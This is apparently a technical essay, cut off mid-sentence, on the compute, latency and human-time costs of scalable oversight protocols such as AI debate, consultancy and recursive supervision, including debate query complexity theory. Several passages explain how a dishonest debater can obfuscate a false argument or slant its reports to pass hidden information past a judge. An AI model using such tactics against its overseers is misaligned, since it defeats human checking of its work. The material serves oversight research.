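# Measuring the Cost of Scalable Oversight and Evaluation Protocols in Deployed Systems

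## Oversight protocols and what their cost figures count

Scalable oversight is the study of how a weaker or busier overseer, either a person or a cheaper model standing in for one, can check the work of a stronger AI system. Some AI output is too hard for a person to check unaided, and some arrives in too large a volume. Legal drafting has both problems. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage of a model's draft has to be right. But paying experts to read a whole contract for each training label would be prohibitively expensive.

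Researchers have responded with protocols, meaning fixed rules about who speaks or checks, in what order, and who decides. The best known is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* as a zero-sum game between two AI agents. Both agents see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument the two sides chose to contest, not every consideration for every destination. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, and Irving and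 colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. They offered a complexity-theory argument that a judge with modest computing power could in principle settle problems far too hard for it to solve alone, and one small experiment. Two agents revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that could not see the rest. The classifier's accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were random and 88.9% when the debating agents chose them.

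Consultancy removes Bob from debate, leaving a single AI system to argue for an answer before the judge. Experimenters mostly use it as a baseline for debate, often requiring the consultant to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that consultancy is also roughly the situation of anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer. This makes it closer to daily practice than debate is.

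Recursive supervision splits a task into smaller ones. Someone who cannot say whether a 200-page lease is fair to the tenant can still ask which clauses impose costs and whether another clause caps each cost. If a sub-question is still too large, the same person (or a model trained to imitate them) splits it again. The answers to the sub-questions are then combined to answer the larger ones. In amplification, the version that Irving and colleagues compare with debate, one module answers questions, a second produces sub-questions and a third assembles the sub-answers. The term also covers checks on other checks, such as a model that criticises another model's criticism.

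A model grader is a language model or classifier that scores or approves another system's output. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a support agent handling a refund. A grader model reads the conversation and judges whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and followed company policy. Ordinary code checks that the ticket is closed and that a refund of at most $100 went through. Code is faster and cheaper, but it cannot judge empathy.

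Debate and amplification began as ways to train models, so some of their cost figures are hard to apply to a deployed system. Under the 2018 debate proposal, the trained agent answers questions directly, with no need for a debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues still run a debate when a user asks a question, but no human takes part. The first model's answer stands unless the second points out a flaw. The same protocol can therefore use a lot of human time per training example and none per answer served.

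### Three meanings of "query"

Theorists often state a protocol's cost as a number of queries, but "query" can mean at least three things, which differ widely in cost.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count transcript queries, which are single bits that the judge reads from either the debate or the original input. This count grows only with the logarithm of the size of the computation in dispute, but their definition explicitly leaves out the length of the transcript. In one of their constructions, a debater has to write down the result of every step of a computation, even though the judge reads almost none of it.

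In the 2023 work, the same word means a question put to a person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgment as an oracle, a black box that returns an answer in one step. The debaters also consult this oracle, but in training they rely on what they have already learned about human judgments, so only the judge's queries reach a real person. The count is therefore a fair measure of how many human labels a training run needs, but a poor measure of how long the labelling takes, because a question counts as one step whether it takes someone ten seconds or an afternoon to answer.

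Engineers usually count model calls (requests to a model), but calls vary in size. A thousand long calls can cost a hundred times as much as a thousand short ones. *Agent Capsules* (2026) divides the cost of a call into three parts: the input text, which every call in a group repeats in full; the delay, part of which is the same regardless of output length; and the output text.

Counting only the judge's computation can leave out most of the computation a protocol uses. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) reports a protocol in which, on the largest test problems, checking an answer took less computation than computing it directly, but the system that had to prove the answer did about 60 times the work of direct computation. The experiment was a proof of concept, and direct computation amounted to looking up entries in a table, which takes very little work, so the factor of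 60 shouldn't be used to predict the overhead of debates between language models.

Round counts need the same care, because papers define a round differently. Suppose two debaters take turns giving a total of six speeches. The 2018 paper would count six rounds, because it treats each statement as a round. The 2023 definition also gives six, because both sides send a message in every round and the side waiting its turn sends an empty one. The 2026 definition counts each pair of speeches as one round, which gives three. This last definition is the easiest to apply to debates in which both sides speak at once.

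### What six speeches cost

Language models read and write tokens, chunks of text that are often a little shorter than a word. Providers charge separately for tokens read (input) and tokens written (output). As of December 2026, Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

Let each of the six speeches run to 500 tokens. The debaters write 3,000 tokens between them. Each speech is a separate model call, though, and each call has to contain everything said so far. The first speaker reads no earlier speech, the second reads 500 tokens, the third 1,000, and so on up to 2,500 for the sixth, which comes to 7,500. Then the judge reads all 3,000. In general, $n$ speeches of $s$ tokens make the debaters read

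$$s\,\bigl(0+1+\dots+(n-1)\bigr)=\frac{s\,n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens. Writing grows in proportion to the number of speeches and reading grows with its square. Twelve speeches would mean 6,000 tokens written and 33,000 reread by the debaters.

These counts leave out the question, which six speakers and a judge must each read. This hardly matters for the question about the holiday in Bali, which is short. But if the question comes with a 20,000-token contract, seven readings add 140,000 tokens, and the length of the speeches barely affects the total.

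Delay adds up differently. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats a system of several model agents as a graph in which an arrow runs from one step to another whenever the second needs the output of the first. If $t(o)$ is the time that step $o$ takes and $c(o)$ its cost, then

$$T=\max_{p}\sum_{o\in p}t(o),\qquad C=\sum_{o}c(o),$$

where $p$ runs over all the chains of dependent steps from start to finish. The longest chain is the critical path. It sets the delay, while every step, on the path or off it, adds to the cost.

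The critical path in the example is seven calls long when the two sides speak in turn. It falls to four calls, one for each of the three rounds and one for the verdict, if both sides speak at the same time and see only the speeches from earlier rounds.

| | Speeches in turn | Both sides at once |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 7 | 7 |
| Tokens written by debaters | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Tokens reread by debaters | 7,500 | 6,000 |
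| Tokens read by the judge | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Calls on the critical path | 7 | 4 |

Recursive supervision makes the gap between cost and delay much wider. Suppose a question splits into five, each of those into five, and each of those into five again. If each split, each bottom-level answer and each assembly of answers takes one call, the total is 187 calls. The critical path is only seven calls long, consisting of three splits, one answer and three assemblies.

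When debaters speak simultaneously, neither can respond to what the other is saying in that turn. Irving and colleagues suggested this format as a remedy for any advantage in going first or second, but warned that the result might be noisier or harder to learn. The limited evidence suggests that little is lost. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) found no significant difference between simultaneous and sequential debate, or between two turns and four, in how far the protocol favoured a truthful agent over a lying one. They tested only 100 grade-school mathematics questions with a single judge model, and they acknowledge that problems this simple may not need long debates.

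Running calls in parallel also doesn't reduce the delay quite in proportion to the number of sequential steps, because a parallel step lasts as long as its slowest call. *Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale* (2026) illustrates this with dice. One die averages 3.5, but the highest of three averages 4.96. For two debaters, the higher of two dice averages about 4.47. Six rolls in sequence therefore total 21 on average and three simultaneous pairs total 13.4, a saving of 36% rather than half. The saving for real calls depends on how much their durations vary.

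The time a model takes to score a paper can vary a lot from call to call. *AgentR A Stateful and Recovery-Aware Software Architecture for LLM-based Auditable Workflows* (2026) reports a median of 22.0 seconds over 44 scoring calls, a mean of 25.4 seconds, and a 95th percentile (p95), which only one call in twenty exceeds, of 48.7 seconds. Tail latency, the delay of the slowest cases, matters a lot in protocols with many steps. If seven calls in a row vary independently, there is a 30% chance that at least one of them is among the slowest 5%. The paper also estimates the time for five papers at 53.3 seconds in parallel and 154.8 seconds in sequence. The parallel estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that the parallel stage lasts as long as one average call, while the slowest of five calls usually takes longer. It also excludes queues and rate limits.

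### Rereading at a discount

When a model processes its input, it computes intermediate states that it uses to generate its output. Prompt caching stores those states so that the next call beginning with the same text can reuse them. The match must be exact from the first token onward, so if one word near the top of a prompt changes, the model must recompute the states from that word on. To be cached, a prompt must have at least 512 tokens on Anthropic's newest models and 1,024 on OpenAI's.

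Saving text to the cache usually costs slightly more than reading it normally, and reusing it costs far less. On its recent models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the ordinary input price for the first write and, on most of them, a tenth of the ordinary price for each later read. If ten requests share a prefix, the prefix costs 1.25 + 9 × 0.1 = 2.15 times the ordinary price of reading it once, compared with ten times without a cache.

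Caching suits debate well because the transcript only grows at the end. Suppose the six speeches are given in turn about a 20,000-token contract, with the debaters and judge all running on Claude Opus 5.5. Ignoring the few tokens of the verdict, the debate costs about 66 cents without caching and about 20 cents with it, including 6 cents for generating the speeches. To get the lower price, the designer has to put the contract and transcript first and each speaker's instructions last, because different instructions at the top would stop the prompts from matching the cached text. A judge running on a different model could not use the stored states, so its input would be charged at full price.

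The debate costs about 31 cents if both opening speeches are requested at the same time. Anthropic makes a cache entry available only after the first response has started, so it charges both requests for processing the contract. Briefly delaying the second request avoids most of the extra cost.

Measurements from working agents support the general picture. In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) ran web-research agents on four models, with 10,000-token instructions and 40 sessions per condition. The best caching strategy for each model cut the cost by 41% to 80%. The wait for the first token of a response fell by only 6% to 31%, and caching the entire context made it longer on GPT-4o. Caching does not speed up the generation of the rest of the response. The savings came mainly from the long fixed instructions, so caching would save much less in a debate about a one-line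 question.

Human judges complicate the accounting because cached states can expire while they think. On Anthropic's service, cached states last five minutes by default, counted from the start of the last request that used them, so if a judge thinks for six minutes, the next call is more expensive. *TraceLab* (2026) puts an upper bound on this effect for a set of coding-agent sessions that cost $40,431 in total. If no cache had expired while users were thinking, the sessions would have cost $35,242, or 13% less.

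### Overhead and mistakes

Compute overhead is the computation spent on oversight divided by the computation spent serving the overseen model. Price can serve as a rough stand-in for computation. A model that reads the contract and writes one 500-token answer costs 9 cents, and debating that answer adds an overhead of roughly 220% with caching and more than 700% without it. Few operators would accept either overhead on every answer. Debating one answer in twenty lowers the figures to 11% and 37% but leaves the other nineteen unchecked, so an overhead figure means little without the share of traffic it covers.

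Checks also make mistakes. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable cases that a check wrongly flags or blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of bad cases that it lets through. The number of mistakes also depends on the base rate, which is the share of traffic that is bad. Suppose 1% of 10,000 support conversations are bad, and a grader has a false positive rate of 2% and a false negative rate of 10%. The grader catches 90 of the 100 bad conversations but also flags 198 good ones, so more than two thirds of its flags are wrong.

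Some of the debate literature uses "false positive" and "false negative" the other way round. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a false positive is a judge endorsing a wrong answer. The operator of a safety filter would call that a false negative, because a bad case got through. The paper reports that debate cut false positives by 7 to 10 percentage points on three of five model pairings, which means that judges missed fewer errors, but this result does not measure false alarms.

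The cost of a check in use has five parts: computation, delay, human time, false positives and false negatives, and the fixed cost of building the check and keeping it accurate. Per-query figures leave out the fixed cost, which can be large. Anthropic recommends starting an evaluation suite with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, comparing model graders closely with human experts, and having a dedicated team run the core infrastructure. Graders also need debugging. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where one grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after a researcher fixed the faults in the test and moved the model to a less restrictive setup. A check needs upkeep as long as it is in use, because the product and the model behind it keep changing.

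## How few bits a debate judge must read, in theory

The most exact results on the cost of oversight concern how much of a debate the judge has to read. In 2018, Irving and colleagues already expected human time to run short, and suggested training a model to predict human verdicts so that people would judge only some of the debates. In February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked how little a judge could read in each debate. They argue that human time is typically one of the most expensive resources in practice, and that earlier theory had established which problems debate can solve but had not counted how much human time it uses. They call the number of queries the judge makes to the transcript Debate Query Complexity, and proved that it grows logarithmically for a very large class of problems.

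In their model, the debate is about a yes-or-no function $f$ of an $n$-bit input $x$. The debaters and the judge all know $f$, and both debaters know $x$. One debater always argues that $f(x)=0$ and writes the bits $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k$. The other always argues that $f(x)=1$ and writes $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_k$. They take turns, one bit at a time, for a fixed number of rounds $k$. The judge follows a fixed program that reads bits from the input or the transcript, chooses each position in light of the bits already read, and announces a verdict $V$. The protocol is valid if the debater who is right can always force the correct verdict:

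$$f(x)=1:\quad \forall\alpha_1\,\exists\beta_1\cdots\forall\alpha_k\,\exists\beta_k\;\;V(x,\alpha,\beta)=1,$$

$$f(x)=0:\quad \exists\alpha_1\,\forall\beta_1\cdots\exists\alpha_k\,\forall\beta_k\;\;V(x,\alpha,\beta)=0.$$

The first line means that whatever the opponent writes, the debater arguing for 1 has a reply that leads to a win. The second line means the same for the debater arguing for 0. Debate Query Complexity, written $DQC(f)$, is the smallest number of bits that a judge must be able to read for a valid protocol to exist. The definition does not limit $k$, so the transcript can be any length, and it does not limit the debaters' computing power.

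An easy case is deciding whether every bit of a million-bit file is a 1. A judge working alone would have to read the whole file to be sure. In a debate, the side that says no writes down the position of a 0, which takes 20 bits. The judge reads those 20 bits and then the one bit at that position, for a total of 21.

### Checking one gate

Few questions come down to a single bit of the input. For the rest, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a technique called cross-examination, in which one debater writes out an entire computation and the other points to one error in it. (The name is older. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, a report on debate experiments at OpenAI in 2019, used it for putting questions to earlier copies of an opponent who cannot compare answers.)

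The computation takes the form of a circuit, a network of gates that each turn two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. If a circuit with $s$ gates computes $f$, then

$$DQC(f)\le \log s+3,$$

with logarithms to base 2, as in the rest of this section. The proof is a protocol with four steps:

1. Alice, who argues that $f(x)=0$, writes down the value of every gate, $s$ bits in all.
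2. Bob, who argues that $f(x)=1$, writes the number of one gate, which takes $\log s$ bits.
3. The judge reads Bob's number, then Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs. If an input is a bit of $x$, the judge reads it from $x$ itself.
4. Bob wins if Alice's value does not follow from the two inputs, or if Bob chose the final gate and Alice's value for it is 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

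If $f(x)=0$, Alice can write the true values, and Bob will find nothing to point to. If $f(x)=1$, the true values end in a 1, which Bob can point to. To end in a 0 instead, Alice has to write a false value somewhere. Because the computation starts from the real input, the first false value in the order of computation has true inputs. It therefore cannot follow from them, and Bob can point to it.

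Suppose a debate is about whether the eight-bit input 10110011 contains an odd number of 1s. It contains five, but Alice has to defend the wrong answer and argue that the number is even. The circuit has seven XOR gates, which output 1 when their inputs differ. Gates 1 to 4 each compare a neighbouring pair of input bits, gate 5 combines gates 1 and 2, gate 6 combines gates 3 and 4, and gate 7 combines gates 5 and 6. Their true values are 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. To get a 0 at gate 7, Alice falsely writes 1 for gate 6. Bob identifies the faulty gate by writing 110, which is 6 in binary. The judge reads those three bits and then Alice's values for gates 6, 3 and 4, which are 1, 0 and 0. An XOR gate can't output 1 from two 0s, so Bob wins. The judge has read six bits, whereas working out the answer alone would have required reading all eight input bits.

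The saving is small here because the circuit is small. With $2^{40}$ gates, the judge reads 43 bits and Alice writes about 1.1 trillion values. The judge reads at most three of those values, but Alice must write all of them because Bob might point to any gate.

### Less writing, more reading or more rounds

A second protocol needs far less writing. It adapts a game that Karchmer and Wigderson devised for studying communication, and it works on circuits of AND and OR gates. Suppose the final gate is an AND and Alice says that its output is 0. At least one of its inputs must then be 0, and Alice points to it. If that input comes from an OR gate, Alice is right only if both of the OR's inputs are 0, so Bob points to one that is supposedly 1. The two sides work down through the circuit like this until they reach a single bit of $x$, which decides the debate. The judge reads one bit for every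 level of the circuit and then the bit of $x$, so

$$DQC(f)\le \text{depth}+1.$$

The transcript is only as long as the circuit is deep, but the judge reads all of it, which means little reading for shallow circuits and a lot for deep ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a circuit with $n^2$ gates and $n$ levels. For a million-bit input, debaters who go through the circuit level by level write about a million bits, and the judge reads them all. With cross-examination, the judge reads only 43 bits, but the debaters write a trillion.

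The judge can sometimes read this little without a debater writing out every gate's value. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about a long simulation in which Alice states the result at the halfway point, Bob says which half contains a mistake, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single step. Suppose the trillion gates form a million levels of a million gates each, and every gate takes its inputs from the level just before. Alice can write out the last level and then one middle level at each of 20 halvings, about 21 million values altogether instead of a trillion. The judge reads Bob's 20 choices, a 20-bit pointer to one gate in the disputed level, and three values, which again comes to 43 bits.

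Halving is slower than cross-examination because it takes about 20 exchanges, each of which must wait for the one before, while cross-examination takes one, in which Alice writes and Bob points. Alice also still has to carry out the whole computation. The judge reads the same number of bits in both protocols, but an operator would care a great deal about the difference between them.

### Why the count stops near log n

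If a function $f$ depends on all $n$ of its input bits, the judge must read at least $\log n$ bits, so $DQC(f) \ge \log n$. The judge's program can branch two ways on each bit it reads, so a program that reads at most $\ell$ bits contains fewer than $2^\ell$ places where it reads a bit. If an input bit is read in none of those places, the same side wins the debate whether that bit is 0 or 1. Each of the $n$ input bits must therefore be read in at least one place, which requires $2^\ell > n$. For a million input bits, the minimum is 20.

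The main theorem covers a much larger class of problems than small circuits do. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the input, even if this takes exponentially long. The slightly larger class PSPACE/poly also allows the computer a polynomial-length string of advice, which may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that

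$$\text{PSPACE/poly}=\{f: DQC(f)\le O(\log n)\}.$$

An example from Irving and colleagues shows where the result comes from. Alice states how many primes there are below $2^{64}$ and how many of those are below $2^{63}$. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half the same way, and after 64 splits they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge checks that the counts add up and tests that number. This is feasible, but the judge has to read several thousand bits of counts.

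The 2026 proof applies cross-examination to the judge's own work. Alice writes out every gate of the calculation the judge would have done, Bob points to one gate, and a new judge checks only that gate. If the original calculation takes a billion gates, the new judge reads 33 bits. Repeating the process does not reduce this number further, because a judge who reads 33 bits may need a circuit of up to $2^{33}$ gates, and cross-examining that circuit would require the next judge to read 36 bits.

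In the other direction, a judge who reads at most $a\log n$ bits can look at only about $n^a$ different places across all possible transcripts. Skipping the rounds the judge would never look at doesn't change who wins, and it leaves a debate of polynomial length. The judge's program fits into a table of polynomial size, which can serve as the advice string. Any problem decided by such a debate is therefore in PSPACE/poly. So whenever debate can settle a problem with a transcript of reasonable length and an efficient judge, it can also settle it with a judge who reads a fixed multiple of $\log n$ bits, where the multiple depends on the problem.

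Randomness would hardly reduce the number of bits the judge must read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a randomised judge who errs at most a third of the time still has to read at least $\log n-3$ bits, which is 17 for a million-bit input. For each position in the input, they take two inputs that differ only there and have opposite answers, and construct one transcript that an honest debater's play could produce on either input. The judge can tell the two cases apart only by reading the input bit at that position. A judge who reads fewer than $\log n-3$ bits misses at least seven eighths of the positions and gets one of the two cases wrong for each position missed, so the error rate is at least 7/16.

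*Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) showed that a coin-tossing judge can settle every problem in PSPACE by reading a constant number of bits of the debate, however long the input is. This doesn't contradict the result above, because the 1995 paper counts only the bits the judge reads from the debate, while the 2026 measure also counts those read from the input. In applications, the difference is small when the input is a one-line question, but reading a long contract may be most of the judge's work.

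The older protocols don't offer people a shortcut, though. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* shortens the transcript to nearly the size of the original judge's circuit by having the debaters write in an error-correcting code and add a specially encoded proof at the end. A program can test a few bits of such a text, but no single bit is a claim that a person could evaluate. The test also catches a false case only with some constant probability, so the judge would have to repeat it to be confident.

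### The figure of 20 queries

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that verification for a million-bit input takes only around 20 queries, regardless of the problem's computational complexity. This figure is their lower bound, and their upper bound is higher and rises with the size of the circuit.

Even with the simplest circuits, the judge reads more than 20 bits when the output depends on a million. Yianni and Allahyar (2026) give a short proof in *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* that a circuit whose output depends on all $N$ inputs has at least $N-1$ gates. For a million bits, that is at least 999,999 gates, so the pointer takes at least 20 bits and the judge reads at least 23 in total. Computing whether the number of 1s is odd takes exactly $N-1$ gates if XOR gates are available. With only AND, OR and NOT, it takes at least $3(N-1)$ two-input gates, as *Convergent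 Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) explains, and that many are enough.

| Circuit for a million-bit input | Values Alice writes | Bits the judge reads |
|---|---|---|
| Odd number of 1s, with XOR gates | 999,999 | 23 |
| Odd number of 1s, with AND, OR and NOT | 2,999,997 | 25 |
| Any circuit of $2^{40}$ gates | about 1.1 trillion | 43 |
| Any circuit of $n^3$ gates | $10^{18}$ | 63 |

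These are all small numbers, and a judge could read 63 bits almost as easily as 20. "Around 20" is a fair description of the easiest questions. "Regardless of the computational complexity" is wrong, because the main theorem applies only to PSPACE/poly and allows a different multiple of $\log n$ for each problem. Most functions lie far outside that class. Shannon proved in 1949 that most functions of $n$ bits need about $2^n/n$ gates, and for a circuit of that size, a judge using cross-examination would have to read almost a million bits, about as many as the input contains.

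Nobody knows whether better protocols could bring the count close to 20 for every problem that computers can solve efficiently. If someone proved that an explicit problem in NP, the class whose yes answers are easy to check given a proof, needed at least $\log n+6$ bits, or 26 for a million-bit input, then the bound $DQC(f)\le\log s+3$ would imply, ignoring rounding, that every circuit for the problem has at least $8n$ gates. Mathematicians have not proved anything that strong. As of November 2026, the best bound that Yianni and Allahyar list for an explicit function is $4n-O(\log n)$ when every kind of two-input gate is allowed, and the record for AND, OR and NOT gates is about $5n$. For a typical problem with a circuit of $2^{40}$ gates, the true minimum is therefore between 20 and 43, and proving that it is as high as 26 would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

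### From bits to human time

Of the 43 bits in the large example, 40 are an address, which a person would not need to read. Software would follow Bob's pointer and show the person one gate with its two inputs. The person would make a single check for a circuit of a thousand gates or a trillion. In this respect the theorem understates the case for debate, because the human's share of the work need not grow even logarithmically with the size of the circuit. But the other three bits represent everything the person has to understand, and the measure counts them the same however hard they are to understand.

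A judge can check a logic gate with three bits and a truth table, but checking a sentence usually takes more context. In Barnes and colleagues' debates about physics puzzles, a dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, "its displacement increases, so the water spills over." The first half is true if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, but the second half follows only if it means the ice and the air together. When challenged on either half, the debater could choose the meaning that supported it. The honest side had trouble explaining this within 250 characters, and the rules let the judge go back to earlier rounds to interpret the final claims. So the judge may need much of the transcript to judge one line. The team aimed for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Its earlier, free-form debates had not worked reliably even with very smart,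 motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

A judge can check some steps without following the rest of the argument. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long that comes down to whether one statement about "free functors" follows from three others on which both sides agree. Someone who has never heard of a functor might still be able to check the logic. The human effort that debate requires depends far more on how often real disagreements reduce to steps like this than on $\log n$, and how often they do is an empirical question.

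Compressing the judge's work is also difficult when the judge is a person, because Alice must write out every gate of the judge's calculation, and nobody can write down a person's judgment as a circuit. This is possible for a model judge. If its verdict took $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations of about a thousand gates each, the checker would read 63 bits, but Alice would have to know the model's weights and write $10^{18}$ values. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the count changes when the judge is an opaque system whose structure the debaters cannot use. They also ask what happens to the total when some of the steps are questions about human values, which have no truth table.

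The theorems apply to a judge who never misreads a step. Human judges do, and because the verdict depends on a single step, one mistake reverses it. Even if people misjudge only 5% of steps on average, their error rate in debates could be higher because dishonest debaters can choose the most confusing steps. Alice can put the false value where people are most likely to overlook it, and a dishonest Bob can point to a true step that looks wrong. Irving and colleagues worry in particular about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. One remedy they suggest is a majority vote among several judges. If three judges each err 5% of the time independently, their majority would be wrong only 0.7% of the time, but the vote would take three times as much human time and would reduce errors very little if the judges all shared the same bias.

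Even when the verdict is correct, the debaters can still choose which true things to tell the judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that, in a related protocol, a debater can slant its reports slightly and still win. The slanted reports pass on information about an unrelated matter, and this information adds up over the rounds. Reading very little offers some protection, since a judge who reads 43 bits can learn at most 43 bits about anything. That protection weakens once the judge also needs to read the surrounding text.

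The measure also does not count the debaters' work. Writing a trillion bits is feasible if each gate is a simple logical operation, but expensive if each step requires reasoning by a language model. At $20 per million output tokens, the price of Claude Opus 5.5, one token per gate for $2^{40}$ gates would cost about $22 million. Bob must also find the false value, which could mean redoing the entire computation.

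Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between language models show the logarithmic scaling that their theory predicts. Experiments have mostly tested more basic questions. Elasky and colleagues, for instance, asked whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal than consultancy or the answer alone, but they did not vary how much of the transcript the judge read. Another open problem is whether the logarithmic scaling holds when the debaters' computing power is limited. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) have since shown that such debaters may have to repeat a debate many times before one of them finds the flaw.

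## What the debaters must compute and how often a debate must be repeated

Debate Query Complexity counts what the judge reads and places no limit on the debaters' computation. Real debaters have limited computation, and a false argument can take much more of it to refute than to make. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater splits a false claim into parts so that both sides know one of the parts is false, but neither can tell which.

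The standard example comes from cryptography. Let $x$ be the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that $x$ is not prime, but no known method finds its factors efficiently. Alice nevertheless argues that $x$ is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and $x$ into 99 ranges and claims of each that it contains no factor. At most two of the 99 claims are false, and Bob can't tell which without factoring $x$. If Bob guesses, Alice divides the chosen range into 99 smaller ones and makes the same claim about each. Three levels down there are 970,299 ranges, and at most two contain a factor.

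The judge cannot just believe Bob when he says there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long and correct argument. A spot check would usually look the same in both cases, since almost every step of the obfuscated argument is true. The problem also occurs outside number theory. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) points out that it arose naturally in Barnes's debate experiments.

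### Writing out every step

The 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, doubly-efficient debate, avoids obfuscation by giving up recursion. It is called doubly efficient because both the judge and the honest debater must work efficiently. The protocol applies cross-examination to a task of $T$ steps, some of which are human judgments. Alice writes out the whole computation, including a prediction of each judgment. Bob disputes a step, and the judge checks it by asking a person at most one question. Alice cannot hide an error because Bob can redo every step.

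The honest debater's work grows as $T\log T$, where $T$ is the number of steps. For a million steps, that is about 20 million operations, times a constant. The number of human-judgment queries does not grow with $T$. Both results hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

The theorems cover two kinds of task, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate with a review of the research on caffeine and learning. In the first kind, the researcher supplies the plan: find the studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, keep the randomised trials that ran for at least six weeks, and analyse the results. Deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes human judgment, and a full review requires many such judgments. In the second kind, the researcher only asks whether caffeine helps, and Alice must also devise a plan and justify it. The two kinds correspond to the classes P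 and NP, for computations that can consult human judgment. In both cases, the length of the written argument must be polynomial in the length of the question, and a sufficiently patient person must be able to check the whole argument.

A constant number of human judgments can still be very large. People disagree about what counts as a clear flaw, so in a second version of the protocol Alice states what share of people would say yes. If Bob objects, the judge polls people to find out. The size of the poll grows with $K^2$, where $K$ measures how strongly the outcome depends on individual judgments. If every judgment's probability shifts by up to one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than $K$ points. An average of many opinions has a small $K$, while the question of whether an odd number of people said yes has a very large one. The published protocol sets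 $d=\lceil 150K\rceil$ and requires $192\,d^2\log 100$ answers, or about 20 million when $K=1$. Even then, it guarantees only that the honest side wins 60% of the time, so the judge would have to repeat the debate and take a majority. Tighter analysis would probably reduce the number greatly, and the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked in the proof language Lean uses different constants, but the theorem alone does not keep the number of human judgments practical.

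Writing out a justification that people can check is a bigger obstacle. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about this work, considers a model that answers a question in a few steps using heuristics from its training. A justification that people could check might be as long as the training data. Recursive debate can shorten the writing because it expands only the disputed step. If the model's own reasoning takes 1,000 steps and each step needs another 1,000 to justify to a person, Alice writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. But if Alice obfuscates, Bob doesn't know which step to dispute and has to check the justifications of all 1,000.

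### Asking Bob for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, keeps the recursion but gives Bob an easier job. Alice splits a claim into $q$ sub-claims, and Bob states how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She earns a reward only if she is right about the direction, and the size of the reward depends on how far off Bob was. The debate continues on that sub-claim, and the last round compares Bob's estimate with human judgment.

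Suppose one of 99 sub-claims is false and nobody knows which. Bob gives each a 1 in 99 chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 1/99. If Alice obfuscates again at the next level, the error shrinks to about 1/9,801. Alice has to find a flaw in Bob's probabilities to be rewarded, so an argument whose flaw nobody can find earns her almost nothing.

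This makes life harder for an honest Alice, because Bob can defeat some correct arguments by casting a little doubt on many sub-claims at once. The protocol therefore requires a correct argument to be stable. Let $z$ be the true answers to the sub-claims, and let $M$ be the rule that combines them into a conclusion. Now replace $z$ with random answers $z'$, each of which is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The errors may be correlated in any way. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon$ and every such $z'$,

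$$\Pr[M(z')\neq M(z)]\le\rho\,\varepsilon.$$

An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 revision corrects the error by using the definition above.

If the only argument Alice can find is unstable, she loses even when the answer is right. An operator would call that a false positive. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this error as the safe way to fail, because the protocol can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when both are unstable.

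A stable argument can reduce the number of debates needed for training. If Bob guesses where the flaw is in an ordinary recursive debate of depth $d$, he needs about $q^d$ debates on average to catch it. With a stable argument, about $\rho^d$ debates are enough for a useful training signal, and $\rho$ can be much smaller than $q$.

Each debate may be very expensive, though. The proof allows for

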